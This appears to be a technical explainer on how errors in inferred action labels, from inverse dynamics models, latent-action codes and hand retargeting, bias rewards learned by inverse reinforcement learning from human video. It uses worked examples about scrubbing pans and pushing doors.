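# How errors in inferred action labels distort preferences learned from human video

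## What is missing when preferences are learned from video?

Preference learning from video means working out what people want from recordings of what they do. It is part of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function, a numerical score that represents someone's preferences, from their behaviour. Most IRL methods start from a list of situations, each paired with the action the person chose in it. Video supplies the situations but not the chosen actions. For example, a film of a kitchen shows a dirty pan and, some minutes later, a clean one, but doesn't record what the cook decided to do. Such a film is called a state-only demonstration, and the person in it is the demonstrator.

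Human videos lack action labels that a robot could execute, as Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*. This gap matters because developers are now buying such videos in quantity. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports on men and women across India who earn money by filming their own housework. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a startup that recruits gig workers to make first-person videos and whose customers include three frontier AI labs.

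A common remedy is to guess the missing actions. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), for instance, turns human footage into synthetic robot footage and labels it with an inverse dynamics model, which predicts each action from the observations before and after it. When the goal is to learn a reward, software first estimates the states from the video frames, and a model guesses the action between each state and the next. An IRL algorithm then fits a reward to the states and guessed actions, and a robot or other system acts to maximize that reward. Each stage takes the previous stage's output as data, so the IRL algorithm treats guessed actions as if they had been recorded.

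Sometimes the missing actions are easy to infer. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application of IRL they know of, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. On a road map, the next street reveals the turn, so a trace of locations is nearly as good as a list of actions. Inferring actions from video of a kitchen is harder, because quite different actions can end in the same frame.

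### The parts of a decision

IRL researchers usually describe behaviour as a Markov decision process. Suppose a woman has a dirty pan after dinner. The *state* is whether the pan is dirty, soaking or clean. Her *actions* are to scrub it now or leave it to soak. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action; scrubbing might produce a clean pan nine times in ten. Her *policy* is the probability that she takes each action in each state. For example, over a hundred evenings she might scrub the dirty pan on eighty and leave it to soak on twenty.

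*Reward* scores what happens at a single step, such as the tedium of scrubbing or the pleasure of an empty sink. *Value* is the sum of the current reward and discounted future rewards. Leaving a pan to soak may have a higher reward tonight than scrubbing it but a lower value, because the pan will still need scrubbing in the morning.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that explains observed behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the standard version, in which the learner already has the states, the actions and the transition probabilities.

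### From a frequency to a preference

Going backwards requires an assumption about how people turn preferences into choices. The simplest is that they always take a best action. That fits the pan badly: someone who sometimes scrubs and sometimes soaks would have to find the two exactly equal. A common alternative treats people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Write Q for the value of an action. With two actions to choose from, the rule comes down to one line:

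ln [ P(scrub) / P(soak) ] = β × [ Q(scrub) − Q(soak) ]

The left side is the log-odds of scrubbing over soaking. On the right, β is the temperature parameter, which sets how closely her choices follow value. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the better action.

She scrubs on eighty evenings and soaks on twenty, so the odds of scrubbing are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so with β set to 1, the learner estimates that scrubbing is worth 1.39 units more to her than soaking. An even split would have given a difference of zero. The learner infers this preference from the counts alone, so the estimate depends on the counts being counts of actions.

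There is less agreement about what the randomness represents than about the formula. Rawat and Rust trace two readings. In an early Bayesian form of IRL, the twenty soaks are errors by someone who would have done better to scrub. Economists reach a formula of the same shape by assuming that she always picks the best option, but for reasons the observer cannot see, such as a sore wrist. Future value is calculated slightly differently under the two readings. The soaks also count as mistakes only under the first, a difference that seems fairly important when inferring someone's preferences.

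### Many rewards, one behaviour

The figure of 1.39 is the difference in value between scrubbing and soaking. To find the difference in reward, the learner has to subtract the difference in future value, but her hundred evenings fit both of the following cases perfectly. If a clean pan tomorrow gives scrubbing a future advantage of 2, then the act of scrubbing scores 0.61 less than soaking, so she dislikes the job and does it for the sake of the pan. If the future favours neither action, then scrubbing scores 1.39 more, and she likes to scrub.

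Setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often she takes it produces a "she likes it" account that fits her behaviour exactly. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It works for any behaviour, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for the inferred rewards. The problem is worse if the learner assumes that people always act optimally. Arora and Doshi note that a reward of zero everywhere then explains the observations, since every action is equally good.

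Some of this ambiguity is only in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted choices the same, so unless the learner knows β from another source, it cannot distinguish strong preferences followed loosely from weak ones followed closely. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best.

The other main source is *potential shaping*, which changes when a payoff arrives without changing what it adds up to. Attach any number you like, Φ, to each state. Pay the demonstrator that number, discounted by one step, on entering a state, and charge her the same number on leaving it:

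new reward = old reward + γ Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here γ is the discount factor. The amount added for reaching each state cancels against the amount subtracted for leaving it, so only the amount subtracted for her starting state remains. That amount is the same whatever she does, so it doesn't change her choices. The two accounts of the pan are related in this way, because the "she likes it" reward credits the benefit of tomorrow's clean pan to tonight's scrubbing.

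More data will not remove the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that even complete knowledge of a Boltzmann-rational policy, including β, does not determine the reward uniquely. The reward can still vary by potential shaping and by shifting reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends related results to much more general state and action spaces. It shows that, in a fixed environment, behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to cases that never occur.

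This ambiguity is harmless in the same kitchen, but it matters if the woman gets a pan that comes clean by itself when she soaks it overnight, because scrubbing then loses its future advantage. The formula now predicts that she will scrub on about 35 evenings in a hundred if she scrubs only for the sake of a clean pan, but still on 80 if she likes scrubbing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude more generally that, for the standard models of choice, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. They also conclude that nobody can guarantee that the reward will transfer to a new environment.

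Shaping rewards that depend on the state the person actually reaches cancel out in any environment. A reward function that depends only on the current state and action can't take the next state into account, so it includes an average of those shaping rewards, calculated with the original transition probabilities. If the probabilities change, the shaping rewards no longer cancel out. Rawat and Rust mention a proof that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. Another solution is to assume the reward of one action in every state, but they describe this assumption as "far from innocuous".

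### What the frames leave undecided

So far, someone has recorded "scrub" or "soak" every evening. Video comes without such labels, and Steinhardt and Evans argue in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that this is a substantive problem. Standard IRL requires state-action pairs and known transition probabilities. Both requirements are reasonable for an expert parking a car, where a computer can log the steering and braking and a simulator can supply the physics. In footage of two pilots flying a plane, the frames give a partial view and often jump forward in time, and an action may be as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod. The data do not separate the pilots' situation from their actions.

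Some model therefore has to connect the frames to actions, and choosing that model means taking a position on how values relate to behaviour. Their example is a pilot who comes under attack and hits back by reflex. An off-the-shelf action classifier, trained to recognise what bodies are doing, will label the blow as an action like any other, and the IRL algorithm will then look for a reward that makes hitting people attractive. A philosopher or a neuroscientist might want to know what went on in the pilot's head before deciding whether he chose to hit back, but using the classifier's label means assuming that he did.

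Similarly, a pan left in water may mean that she decided to soak it, or that a phone call interrupted her. If phone calls caused ten of the twenty apparent soaks, her real choices were 80 to 10, and the gap in value is 2.08 instead of 1.39. Mistakes about which actions were available also distort the inferred preferences. If she had run out of washing-up liquid, an algorithm that assumes she could have scrubbed will wrongly infer a preference from her not scrubbing.

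Steinhardt and Evans say the algorithm can't detect and correct its own errors, because it never observes the mental processes that link rewards to actions. It scores a candidate reward by how well that reward explains the classifier's labels. More video would add more mislabeled actions in the same proportion.

Predictive accuracy isn't much of a safeguard either. They imagine someone who does dull work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys the work for its own sake predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a slight error about how the work leads to it can easily be less accurate.

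Steinhardt and Evans argue from examples; they did not run a reward learner on video with different classifiers and compare the results. Part of their argument is also dated, because recognising a small hand movement has become much easier in the roughly ten years since the post. But better movement recognition does not help with the reflex example, where everyone agrees about what the arm did. Evidence from outside the frames, such as a phone log or her own account, might help there.

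### Copying people and finding out what they want

How much a wrong reward matters depends on what the reward is for. Getting a machine to imitate a demonstrator doesn't require a reward, because a learner can copy a policy directly from states and actions without assuming that the actions were good. When a reward is used for imitation, it is only a tool, and Skalse and Abate argue that it is not fundamentally important for the inferred preferences to match the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as they help. They consider the match crucial when the aim is to understand someone's preferences.

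In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) trained a model on human video to predict how objects move from one frame to the next, then rewarded a robot when objects moved as predicted. This meant they didn't have to infer actions, and an hour of practice could raise the robot's success rate on a task by over 30%. "Preference" here means roughly how objects tend to move when people do the task. The result is evidence about the robot's success, which was their aim, but it doesn't show whether the people in the videos cared about any of those movements.

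The other aim is to find out what someone wants, usually in order to act well in circumstances the recordings do not cover. Economists have long done this. In Denmark, for example, taxes on new cars have been very high and have varied little over the years, so researchers could not tell from past behaviour alone what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred buyers' preferences under the high tax and then used them to simulate other rates. Arora and Doshi's general reason for inferring a reward is that it still applies after changes in the environment that would make a copied policy useless.

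A mistaken reward also carries over to new situations. If a robot copies a woman filmed washing dishes, errors in the action labels will make it scrub a little too often or too seldom, in situations much like those on film. If it instead wrongly infers that she enjoys scrubbing, it may leave her all the pans. It looks for whatever scores highest under the inferred reward, including in situations she never faced, so her own behaviour no longer limits the error.

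Accurate labels are not enough for this second aim either. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his actions well, and would do so in many hypothetical situations, but an assistant acting on that model might offer him cigarettes. People who know something about addiction would hesitate to say that Bob wants them, but their reasons are hard to write down as formal assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans think a standard IRL algorithm would infer the wrong values for Bob even with unlimited data on his behavior.

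## How do existing methods recover the missing actions?

Every method for recovering missing actions needs some knowledge of actions from outside the video. A machine can learn this by trying things out, people can log their own keystrokes, and software can measure where a person's hands are. Researchers built nearly all of these methods to help machines copy behaviour, so they tested how accurate the labels were or how well the machines copied, and did not test inferred rewards.

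### Learning the actions by trying them

Most current methods descend from behavioural cloning from observation (BCO). *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) starts from how people learn from each other. Someone watching a YouTube tutorial never sees the signals that move the demonstrator's muscles, but can copy the task because they have long experience of moving their own body.

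BCO gives a software agent that kind of experience first. The agent acts at random for a while and records the state before each action, the action itself and the state afterwards. These records train an inverse dynamics model (IDM). Training looks for the model parameters, θ, that make the agent's real actions as probable as possible:

θ* = the θ that maximises ∏ p(aᵢ | sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁; θ)

Here sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ are the states before and after step i, aᵢ is the action the agent took between them, and ∏ means the product of the probabilities for all recorded steps. If there are only a few possible actions, the model gives a probability for each. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, it gives the centre and width of a bell curve.

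BCO then labels the demonstrations by running the IDM over each pair of successive states and recording the most probable action. Suppose a robot has practised scrubbing and soaking pans, and its IDM is then applied to video of the woman at her sink. If the IDM gives a 70% chance of scrubbing for some blurry transition, BCO will record "scrub" every time a transition like that occurs, even if she was doing something else in three cases out of ten.

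Finally, BCO clones the behaviour, which means fitting a policy that makes the guessed actions as probable as possible:

φ* = the φ that maximises ∏ π(ãᵢ | sᵢ; φ)

The policy is π, its parameters are φ, and the mark over the a shows that the action is a guess. The formula resembles the one for the IDM but omits the next state, because an agent choosing an action can't see the result yet. This is ordinary behavioural cloning, and the algorithm treats a guessed action exactly as it would treat a recorded one. An IRL algorithm could be used at this step instead.

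BCO also splits each state into a part about the agent and a part about the task. In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a target that moved between episodes, and the IDM received only the arm's state. The same IDM can therefore be used for any task with that arm, but the method assumes that the demonstrator has the same arm. This was true in the experiments because the demonstrators were software agents trained in the same simulators, but it would not be true if a robot learned from watching a human cook.

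An agent that acts at random may learn little about the situations an expert gets into. In a variant called BCO(α), the agent therefore tries out its new policy after cloning, refits the IDM with the results, relabels the demonstrations and clones them again, repeating this until the policy stops improving. α sets the length of each round as a fraction of the original exploration. For a simulated four-legged "ant", the hardest task, the original exploration took 500,000 steps, so an α of 0.01 meant 5,000 more steps in each round.

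Larger values of α produced policies that imitated the demonstrator better, which Torabi and colleagues attribute to better estimates of the demonstrator's actions. That is plausible, but they measured the agent's score on the task, not the accuracy of the inferred labels. They could have counted how many labels were right, because they had the demonstrators' true actions and gave them to the rival methods.

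### Paying people to log their keys

Random exploration is ineffective in a game like Minecraft. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for a player already facing a tree, so an agent pressing buttons at random would almost never fell one. An IDM trained on that agent's experience would have almost no examples of chopping down a tree. BCO(α) has a related weakness, because if the IDM labels part of a demonstration badly, the agent has to do something similar to that part itself before the IDM can improve.

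Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, got round this by paying contractors $20 an hour to play Minecraft while a program recorded the screen, their key presses and their mouse movements. At first their only instruction was to play as they normally would, and later some of them had specific jobs, such as gathering as much wood as possible. The IDM trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings. The contractors' play was the training policy, meaning the behaviour that produced the labelled data.

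The VPT model takes in 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, and predicts the action at every frame. Later frames help a lot. If the inventory screen opens in the next frame, for example, the player almost certainly just pressed the key that opens it. Frames near the end of a clip have few later frames to draw on, so Baker and colleagues moved the window along 64 frames at a time and kept only the labels from the middle 64. The model predicts whether each key was up or down and which of 11 ranges the mouse movement fell into along each axis, with finer ranges for small movements.

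The IDM predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy on contractor recordings held back from training. Its predictions accounted for about 97% of the variation in mouse movements (R² of 0.97). Averages like these can be high even if the model usually misses a key that players seldom press.

The IDM was also about a hundred times as data-efficient at recovering actions as a model trained on the same recordings was at predicting what a player would do next. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because the mechanics of a game are much simpler than the range of things people do in it.

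They then searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. Much was unsuitable because it came from other versions of the game or had logos or the player's face over the picture. Paid workers sorted 8,800 sample frames, and a classifier trained on their answers cut the collection to about 70,000 hours. The IDM labelled all the remaining video, giving roughly 36 hours of inferred labels for every hour of recorded ones.

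The 90.6% figure describes only the contractors, because nobody knows which keys the people in the web videos pressed. There is some evidence that the two groups differ. Baker and colleagues trained a copying policy on the labelled web videos and tested it on the contractors' play. After the seventh pass through the training data, its predictions of the contractors' actions got steadily worse, while its predictions on the web videos kept improving. They suggest that the contractors may have played differently, or that the web videos may have looked different. In either case, I expect the labels on the web videos to be somewhat less accurate than 90.6%.

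Baker and colleagues also removed the frames in which the player did nothing. The contractors did nothing in 35% of frames, perhaps because they were waiting for something or fetching a glass of water, but early models trained to copy them did nothing far more often, sometimes in 95% of frames. Removing these frames makes sense if the aim is an agent that keeps playing the game. It would be a problem for inferring preferences, because choosing not to act can be evidence of what someone wants, as when the woman leaves the pan alone.

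VPT, unlike BCO, treats each label in its training objective as a random draw from the IDM's probabilities, so a transition with a 70% chance of being a scrub is labeled "scrub" about seven times in ten. The total for each action will then be accurate as long as the IDM's probabilities are accurate for the people in the videos.

The contractor data for the IDM cost around $40,000, though later tests suggested that 100 hours, or $2,000 worth, might have been enough. That estimate is based on how often models trained on the IDM's labels crafted items, which stopped improving at about 100 hours. The labels themselves may have kept improving with more data.

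This method is still in use. *D2E* (2025) describes an IDM trained on recordings of many games, drawn from a collection of more than 2,600 hours. The IDM can infer actions in games outside its training data, and its developers use it to label YouTube videos of a wide range of games.

### Codes in place of actions

Most of what people do leaves no record comparable to a keyboard log. Latent-action methods first learn a code for each kind of change in the video, then work out which action each code stands for. Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2019), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, compare this to watching a friend play a video game before trying it yourself. You can see the character run and jump, and then you need only a few presses to learn which button does which.

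Their method, ILPO, assumes that the number of possible actions is known and that an action always has the same result in the same state. For each state, a model predicts one possible change per code. Training then corrects only the prediction that came closest to what happened:

loss = the smallest value, over all codes z, of ‖Δ − G(s, z)‖²

Δ is the real change from one state to the next, and G(s, z) is the change that the model predicts for code z. Training corrects only the prediction closest to Δ. If a character can move one step left or one step right, this lets one code settle on "left" and another on "right". Correcting every prediction would pull them all towards the average change, which is near zero if both moves are common. ILPO also learns how likely the demonstrator is to use each code in each state.

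ILPO attaches real actions to the codes by having an agent take a limited number of steps in the game. After each step, it finds the code whose prediction best fits what happened and pairs it with the action the agent took. The pairing can depend on the state, because "up" looks like "down" to a character that is upside down. But a code stands for a kind of change, which isn't quite the same as an action. A character that walks into a wall stays where it is, so ILPO may treat this as a separate action even though the player is pressing the same key.

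LAPO, the method Schmidt and Jiang (2023) present in *Learning to Act without Actions*, does not use a fixed list of actions. It trains two networks together. An encoder takes the frames before and after a change and produces a code. A predictor takes only the earlier frames and the code, and reconstructs the later frame. Training reduces the squared difference between the reconstruction and the real frame.

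Without a restriction, the encoder could copy the whole later frame into the code. LAPO prevents this with a bottleneck, which limits how much information the code can carry. It also replaces each code with the nearest entry in a limited codebook, a step called vector quantisation. The predictor already has the earlier frame, so a small code is most useful if it describes what changed. In a predictable game, the shortest description of what changed is often the player's action.

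LAPO then labels every transition with its code and trains a policy to copy the codes. A small decoder, trained on transitions with known actions, turns the codes into real actions. Fewer than 256 such transitions were enough for the decoded policy to match an agent trained from scratch for 4 million steps.

The demonstrations came from trained software agents playing 16 simple games. Schmidt and Jiang chose them partly because they could look up the true actions. In games such as Maze and BigFish, the plotted codes formed neat clusters that matched the true actions. The clusters were more broken up in games such as CoinRun, where the view follows the character and new scenery keeps appearing. The predictor can't predict the new scenery, so the code has to describe it as well as the action. Moving backgrounds in ordinary video cause a similar problem.

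Delayed effects are another limitation. Schmidt and Jiang point out that if an action takes a while to show up on screen, LAPO will place it at the moment its effect appears. If a cook turned down the gas off camera, for instance, LAPO would place that action when the pan stopped bubbling.

*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to robots and to video of people handling objects. Its system, LAPA, compares two frames a fixed interval apart and represents the change as a short string of codes. A large vision-language model learns to predict those codes from the current frame and a written instruction. The researchers then replace the model's output layer and train the model on a small set of robot recordings with known actions. For their real robot, they used 150 demonstrations of each task.

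They also compared codes with labels from a VPT-style IDM. In a simulated block-pushing test with 1,000 labelled demonstrations, policies trained on codes succeeded 62% of the time on familiar tasks, against 44% for policies trained on IDM labels. In a different test with 7,000 labelled demonstrations, the two scored 73% and 72%, probably because the extra data made the IDM more accurate. These results, which are again about imitation, suggest that codes are most useful when real labels are scarce.

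LAPA's codes also capture camera movement, which Ye and colleagues think could help with tasks such as navigation. It is less helpful for inferring preferences, because a camera wobble is little evidence of what the cook wants. A more basic problem is that the codes have no labels. An IRL algorithm could fit rewards to them directly, but finding that the cook values code 7 above code 3 is no use until someone works out that code 7 means scrubbing.

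*What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) compared a range of latent-action methods and found that LAPO is still a strong baseline. Most newer versions keep its bottleneck and add hints about which changes count as actions, and *LAFP* (2026) describes several of these versions. CoMo gives the encoder the difference between two frames instead of the later frame, which makes the later frame harder to copy. UniVLA uses the written instruction to reduce the influence of irrelevant movement. Methods designed to avoid action labels have also started using some again. LAOM, for example, uses a small number of true labels while it learns the codes. According to *LAFP*, studies consistently find that true labels for around 10% of the data significantly improve the resulting imitation.

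*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a version of LAPO's training objective with an added term for the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of the codes recovers suitable representations of actions. Because of those conditions, the proof doesn't guarantee that codes learned from kitchen videos will correspond to actions a cook would recognise. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* found that quick tests of code quality are good enough to weed out poor models but not to rank similar ones.

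### Reading actions from the body

Video of people has an advantage over video of games because the body performing the action is often visible. Hand-pose reconstruction software can estimate the three-dimensional position of the wrist and fingers in each frame. Retargeting then converts the human pose into a robot pose. It maps the human fingers onto the robot's fingers, and for the arm it uses inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that would put the wrist in a given position. Those angles become the action labels.

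Converting human hand poses into robot hand poses is never exact. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* explains that the reconstructed poses are imprecise and that human and robot hands differ in shape and in how their joints move. Even a perfect conversion would copy only the hand's pose, not how firmly it should grip.

The virtual try-on method, RoboTryOn, involves more steps. It replaces the person in a video with a robot but keeps the movement, much as shopping software can show a customer in a new coat. It first picks out key frames, mostly moments when the hands slow down, and an image model paints a robot arm over the human one in each. A video model then fills in the movement between key frames, guided by a skeleton of the person's hand. Finally, an IDM takes pairs of synthetic frames one second apart and predicts the 20 joint commands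 that would move the robot from one to the other.

This IDM learned from about nine hours of recordings of three robots that people controlled remotely. It estimates wrist positions less accurately than hand-pose reconstruction does, so RoboTryOn takes the wrist position from the human video and uses inverse kinematics to fit the arm to it. The finger positions still come from the IDM, so each final label combines two separate estimates.

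To test the labels, the researchers had a simulated robot carry them out without adjusting to what it saw. It completed the task in 69.7% of 66 episodes, compared with 34.8% when it followed labels from ordinary retargeting. Retargeting usually brought the hand close to the object but failed to get a secure grasp.

This is a different kind of accuracy from VPT's. A Minecraft player either pressed a key or didn't, but a person picking up a bottle never gave any commands to a robot, so there are no true labels to compare with. The replay test measures whether the labels work, so a robot that picked up the bottle quite differently from the person would still pass.

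Some features of the method would be awkward for anyone using its output to infer preferences:

- RoboTryOn works out the robot's recorded state from the labels themselves, by taking the command from four steps earlier. A wrong label therefore produces a wrong state as well, whereas in the pan example only the actions were guesses.
- The labels contain no information about force, so a hard scrub and a gentle wipe that look the same would get the same label.
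- The researchers can slow the human movement down to the robot's usual pace, which improved success on familiar tasks from 75.9% to 85.7%. It would also remove any sign that the person was in a hurry.

### Labellers that learn from their own play

Two systems from 2026 return to BCO's idea of learning from the agent's own experience, but they use video to direct the exploration. In *ASH*, Schneider, Sun and colleagues (2026) built an agent that plays Pokémon Emerald and a Zelda game by looking at the screen and pressing buttons. Its IDM is first trained only on random play from the beginning of the game. Four copies of the agent then play until one goes 20 minutes without reaching anything new. ASH then retrains the IDM on the agents' play and some more random play, and searches a collection of YouTube videos (about 22,000 for Pokémon) for scenes like the one where the agent is stuck. The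 retrained IDM labels those videos with actions, and the agents learn from them and continue playing.

Over one run of Pokémon, the IDM's accuracy rose from 60% to 81%. Schneider and colleagues measured this on the agent's play in a separate run, not on that of the human players in the YouTube videos. The measurement also covers only the four movement buttons, because presses of the A and B buttons often look the same on screen. In Pokémon games, A usually confirms a choice and B cancels it, so the test leaves out some of the buttons that would reveal most about what a player wants.

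*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, a method that relies on a video planner, a model that generates video of what successful play would look like from the current moment. The IDM starts untrained. It guesses which action would produce the next planned frame, and the agent carries out that action with some random variation added. Most early guesses are wrong, but the system records what the agent did and what happened next, and that record is a correct training example whatever the plan was.

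The random variation matters when the agent has to do something new, such as mine its first block. The planner keeps proposing the same next frame until an action happens to produce it, and the IDM can then learn from that action. In one Minecraft test, the agent chopped down a tree in every trial after practicing this way, while a version whose IDM had learned from random walks never did.

Mirror trains its planner on human video, and its inverse dynamics model (IDM) turns the planned frames into actions. A researcher studying preferences could run the same IDM on real video, but Mirror's main results cover task success, so they don't show how accurate the action labels would be.

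In the Atari tests, the expert agent often pressed the fire button when it had no effect. Mirror's IDM couldn't detect those presses and didn't reproduce them, and in two games Mirror scored 10% and 25% higher than the expert. Leaving out useless presses improves a copy but makes the record of what the expert did inaccurate. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that actions with no visible trace can't be inferred from video alone, and expect a small amount of action data to solve the problem in practice. Such data could show how often people press a button for no reason, but not whether a particular person pressed it at a particular moment.

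The table lists what each method relies on and what its developers measured. Nobody has the true actions for unlabelled human video, so the percentages are based on data from contractors, software agents or simulated replays.

| Method | What supplies the labels | What it assumes | What the developers measured, and on whose behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCO, from Torabi and colleagues | An IDM trained on the agent's own exploration | The demonstrator's body works like the agent's | Task scores, with software agents as demonstrators |
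| VPT, from Baker and colleagues | An IDM trained on 1,962 hours of logged human play | People in web videos play much like the contractors | 90.6% accuracy for keys and an R² of 0.97 for the mouse, on contractors' play |
| ILPO, from Edwards and colleagues | Codes for kinds of change, matched to actions by a little practice | A known number of actions with predictable results | Task scores, in simple control tasks and a platform game |
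| LAPO, from Schmidt and Jiang | Codes from a bottleneck, decoded with a few true labels | Actions have prompt, visible effects | How well codes cluster by true action, and task scores, with software agents as demonstrators |
| LAPA, from Ye and colleagues | Codes from robot or human video, then training on labelled robot data | Changes between frames mostly reflect useful actions | Success of robots trained on the codes |
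| Retargeting, as tested in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* | Reconstructed hand poses converted to robot poses | Human poses have close robot equivalents | 34.8% success when a simulated robot replayed labels from human videos |
| RoboTryOn, from the same paper | An IDM applied to synthetic robot video, with corrected wrist positions | The synthetic video is faithful and force can be ignored | 69.7% success in the same replay test |
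| ASH, from Schneider and colleagues | An IDM that retrains on the agent's own play | Actions are visible on screen and useful videos exist | 81% accuracy for four movement buttons, on the agent's play in another run |
| Mirror, from Ryu and colleagues | An IDM trained on play that a video planner directs | A capable planner and freedom to practise | Task success of the agent itself |

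## Why are the recovered actions wrong in systematic ways?

An IDM can label nine out of ten actions correctly and still misrepresent what someone prefers. If it mistook as many of the woman's scrubs for soaks as soaks for scrubs, her totals would still be right. In practice, mistakes in one direction tend to outnumber those in the other. These errors are systematic, meaning their rate depends on the action, the situation or the person, so they don't average out. Most of the evidence on them again concerns label accuracy and imitation, not inferred rewards.

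### The habits of the training policy

Suppose one frame shows a closed door and the next shows it open. The person in front of it may have pushed it, or she may have waited until someone on the other side opened it. To choose between these, an IDM needs to combine how often each action leads to an open door with how often people push in the first place. Bayes' rule does this:

P(action | before, after) ∝ P(after | before, action) × P(action | before)

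The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for the different actions still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The first term on the right describes how the door behaves, which is the same for everyone. The last term is a policy, which differs from person to person.

Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, point out that an inverse model is therefore not well defined by itself, because it depends on the policy that produced the actions. Labelling a demonstrator's video correctly requires her own policy in the last term, and nobody knows that policy without already having her actions. An IDM learns the frequencies of its training policy instead. (The gap between the inverse models that fit two different policies is known as inverse dynamics disagreement.)

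A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the door opens 90% of the time if she pushes and 60% if she waits. The people who supplied the training data were impatient and pushed 80% of the time, but the demonstrator pushes only 20% of the time.

Under the training policy, the odds of a push are 4 to 1 before the outcome is known. An open door is one and a half times as likely after a push as after a wait, so seeing one raises the odds to 6 to 1, or a probability of 85.7%. A door that stays shut is four times as likely after a wait as after a push, so seeing one lowers the odds to even, or 50%. A perfectly trained IDM will learn these two probabilities, which are correct for the people it was trained on. For the demonstrator, the odds of a push start at 1 to 4, so the correct probabilities are 27.3% if the door opens and 5.9% if it stays shut.

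She sees the door open 66% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6). If each label is a random draw from the IDM's probabilities, as in VPT, the share of "push" labels is:

0.66 × 0.857 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.736

So a woman who pushes 20% of the time appears to push 73.6% of the time. A confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true action, shows where the extra pushes come from:

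| What she did | Labelled "push" | Labelled "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed | 82.1% | 17.9% |
| Waited | 71.4% | 28.6% |

The usual accuracy test does little to reveal this. On new data from the impatient people, the IDM's best guess is right 80% of the time, but guessing "push" every time without looking at the video would score the same. On the demonstrator's video, only 39% of the sampled labels are right.

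Recording the most probable action, as BCO does, can be even worse. An open door is then always labeled "push", while for a shut door "push" and "wait" are equally probable. If the training policy had pushed slightly more than 80% of the time, a shut door would always be labeled "push" too, and the demonstrator would appear never to wait.

More data doesn't remove the bias from either kind of label. More recordings of the impatient people bring the IDM closer to 85.7% and 50%, and more video of the demonstrator only makes the 73.6% figure more precise. Someone who knew exactly how the door behaves could correct for the bias, but an ordinary reward learner uses the labels without correcting them.

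Training the IDM on random actions still biases its labels, because random behaviour is also a policy. If the training policy pushes half the time, the IDM assigns pushing a probability of 60% when the door opens and 20% when it stays shut. The demonstrator then appears to push 46.4% of the time, which is closer to the true rate than 73.6% but still more than double it.

The training policy doesn't affect the inferred label when only one action could have produced the change on screen. Sun and colleagues say an inverse model makes sense when the dynamics are "deterministic and bijective", meaning that each action has one result and each result has one possible cause. Turns on a road map and opening the inventory in Minecraft both come close to this. But when more than one key could have produced the change, VPT's label for a YouTube player will lean towards whatever the paid contractors usually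 pressed in that situation.

Sun and colleagues conclude that labelling with an inverse dynamics model (IDM) has no general performance guarantee unless the training actions come from the expert. They show mathematically what can go wrong, but they didn't measure the error in real labels. That error will depend on how ambiguous the video is and how much the policy that produced the training actions differs from the expert's.

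### Codes that follow the biggest movement

Latent-action methods learn their codes without a labelled training policy to copy. Their main weakness is that they can confuse the person's actions with other movement in the video.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied a version simple enough to solve with algebra. It treats each observation as a list of numbers and assumes that the next observation is a sum:

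o′ = o + q + ε

Here o is the current observation, q is the change caused by the person's action, and ε is every other change, such as someone walking past or the camera shaking. The encoder and predictor have the same roles as in LAPO, but both are linear, so they can only multiply their inputs by fixed numbers and add the results.

Zhang and colleagues proved that if q and ε are unrelated to o, training this system amounts to principal component analysis of q + ε. This method summarises data by the few directions in which it varies most, and it cannot separate q from ε. If the passer-by causes more variation than the person's hands, the code will represent the passer-by.

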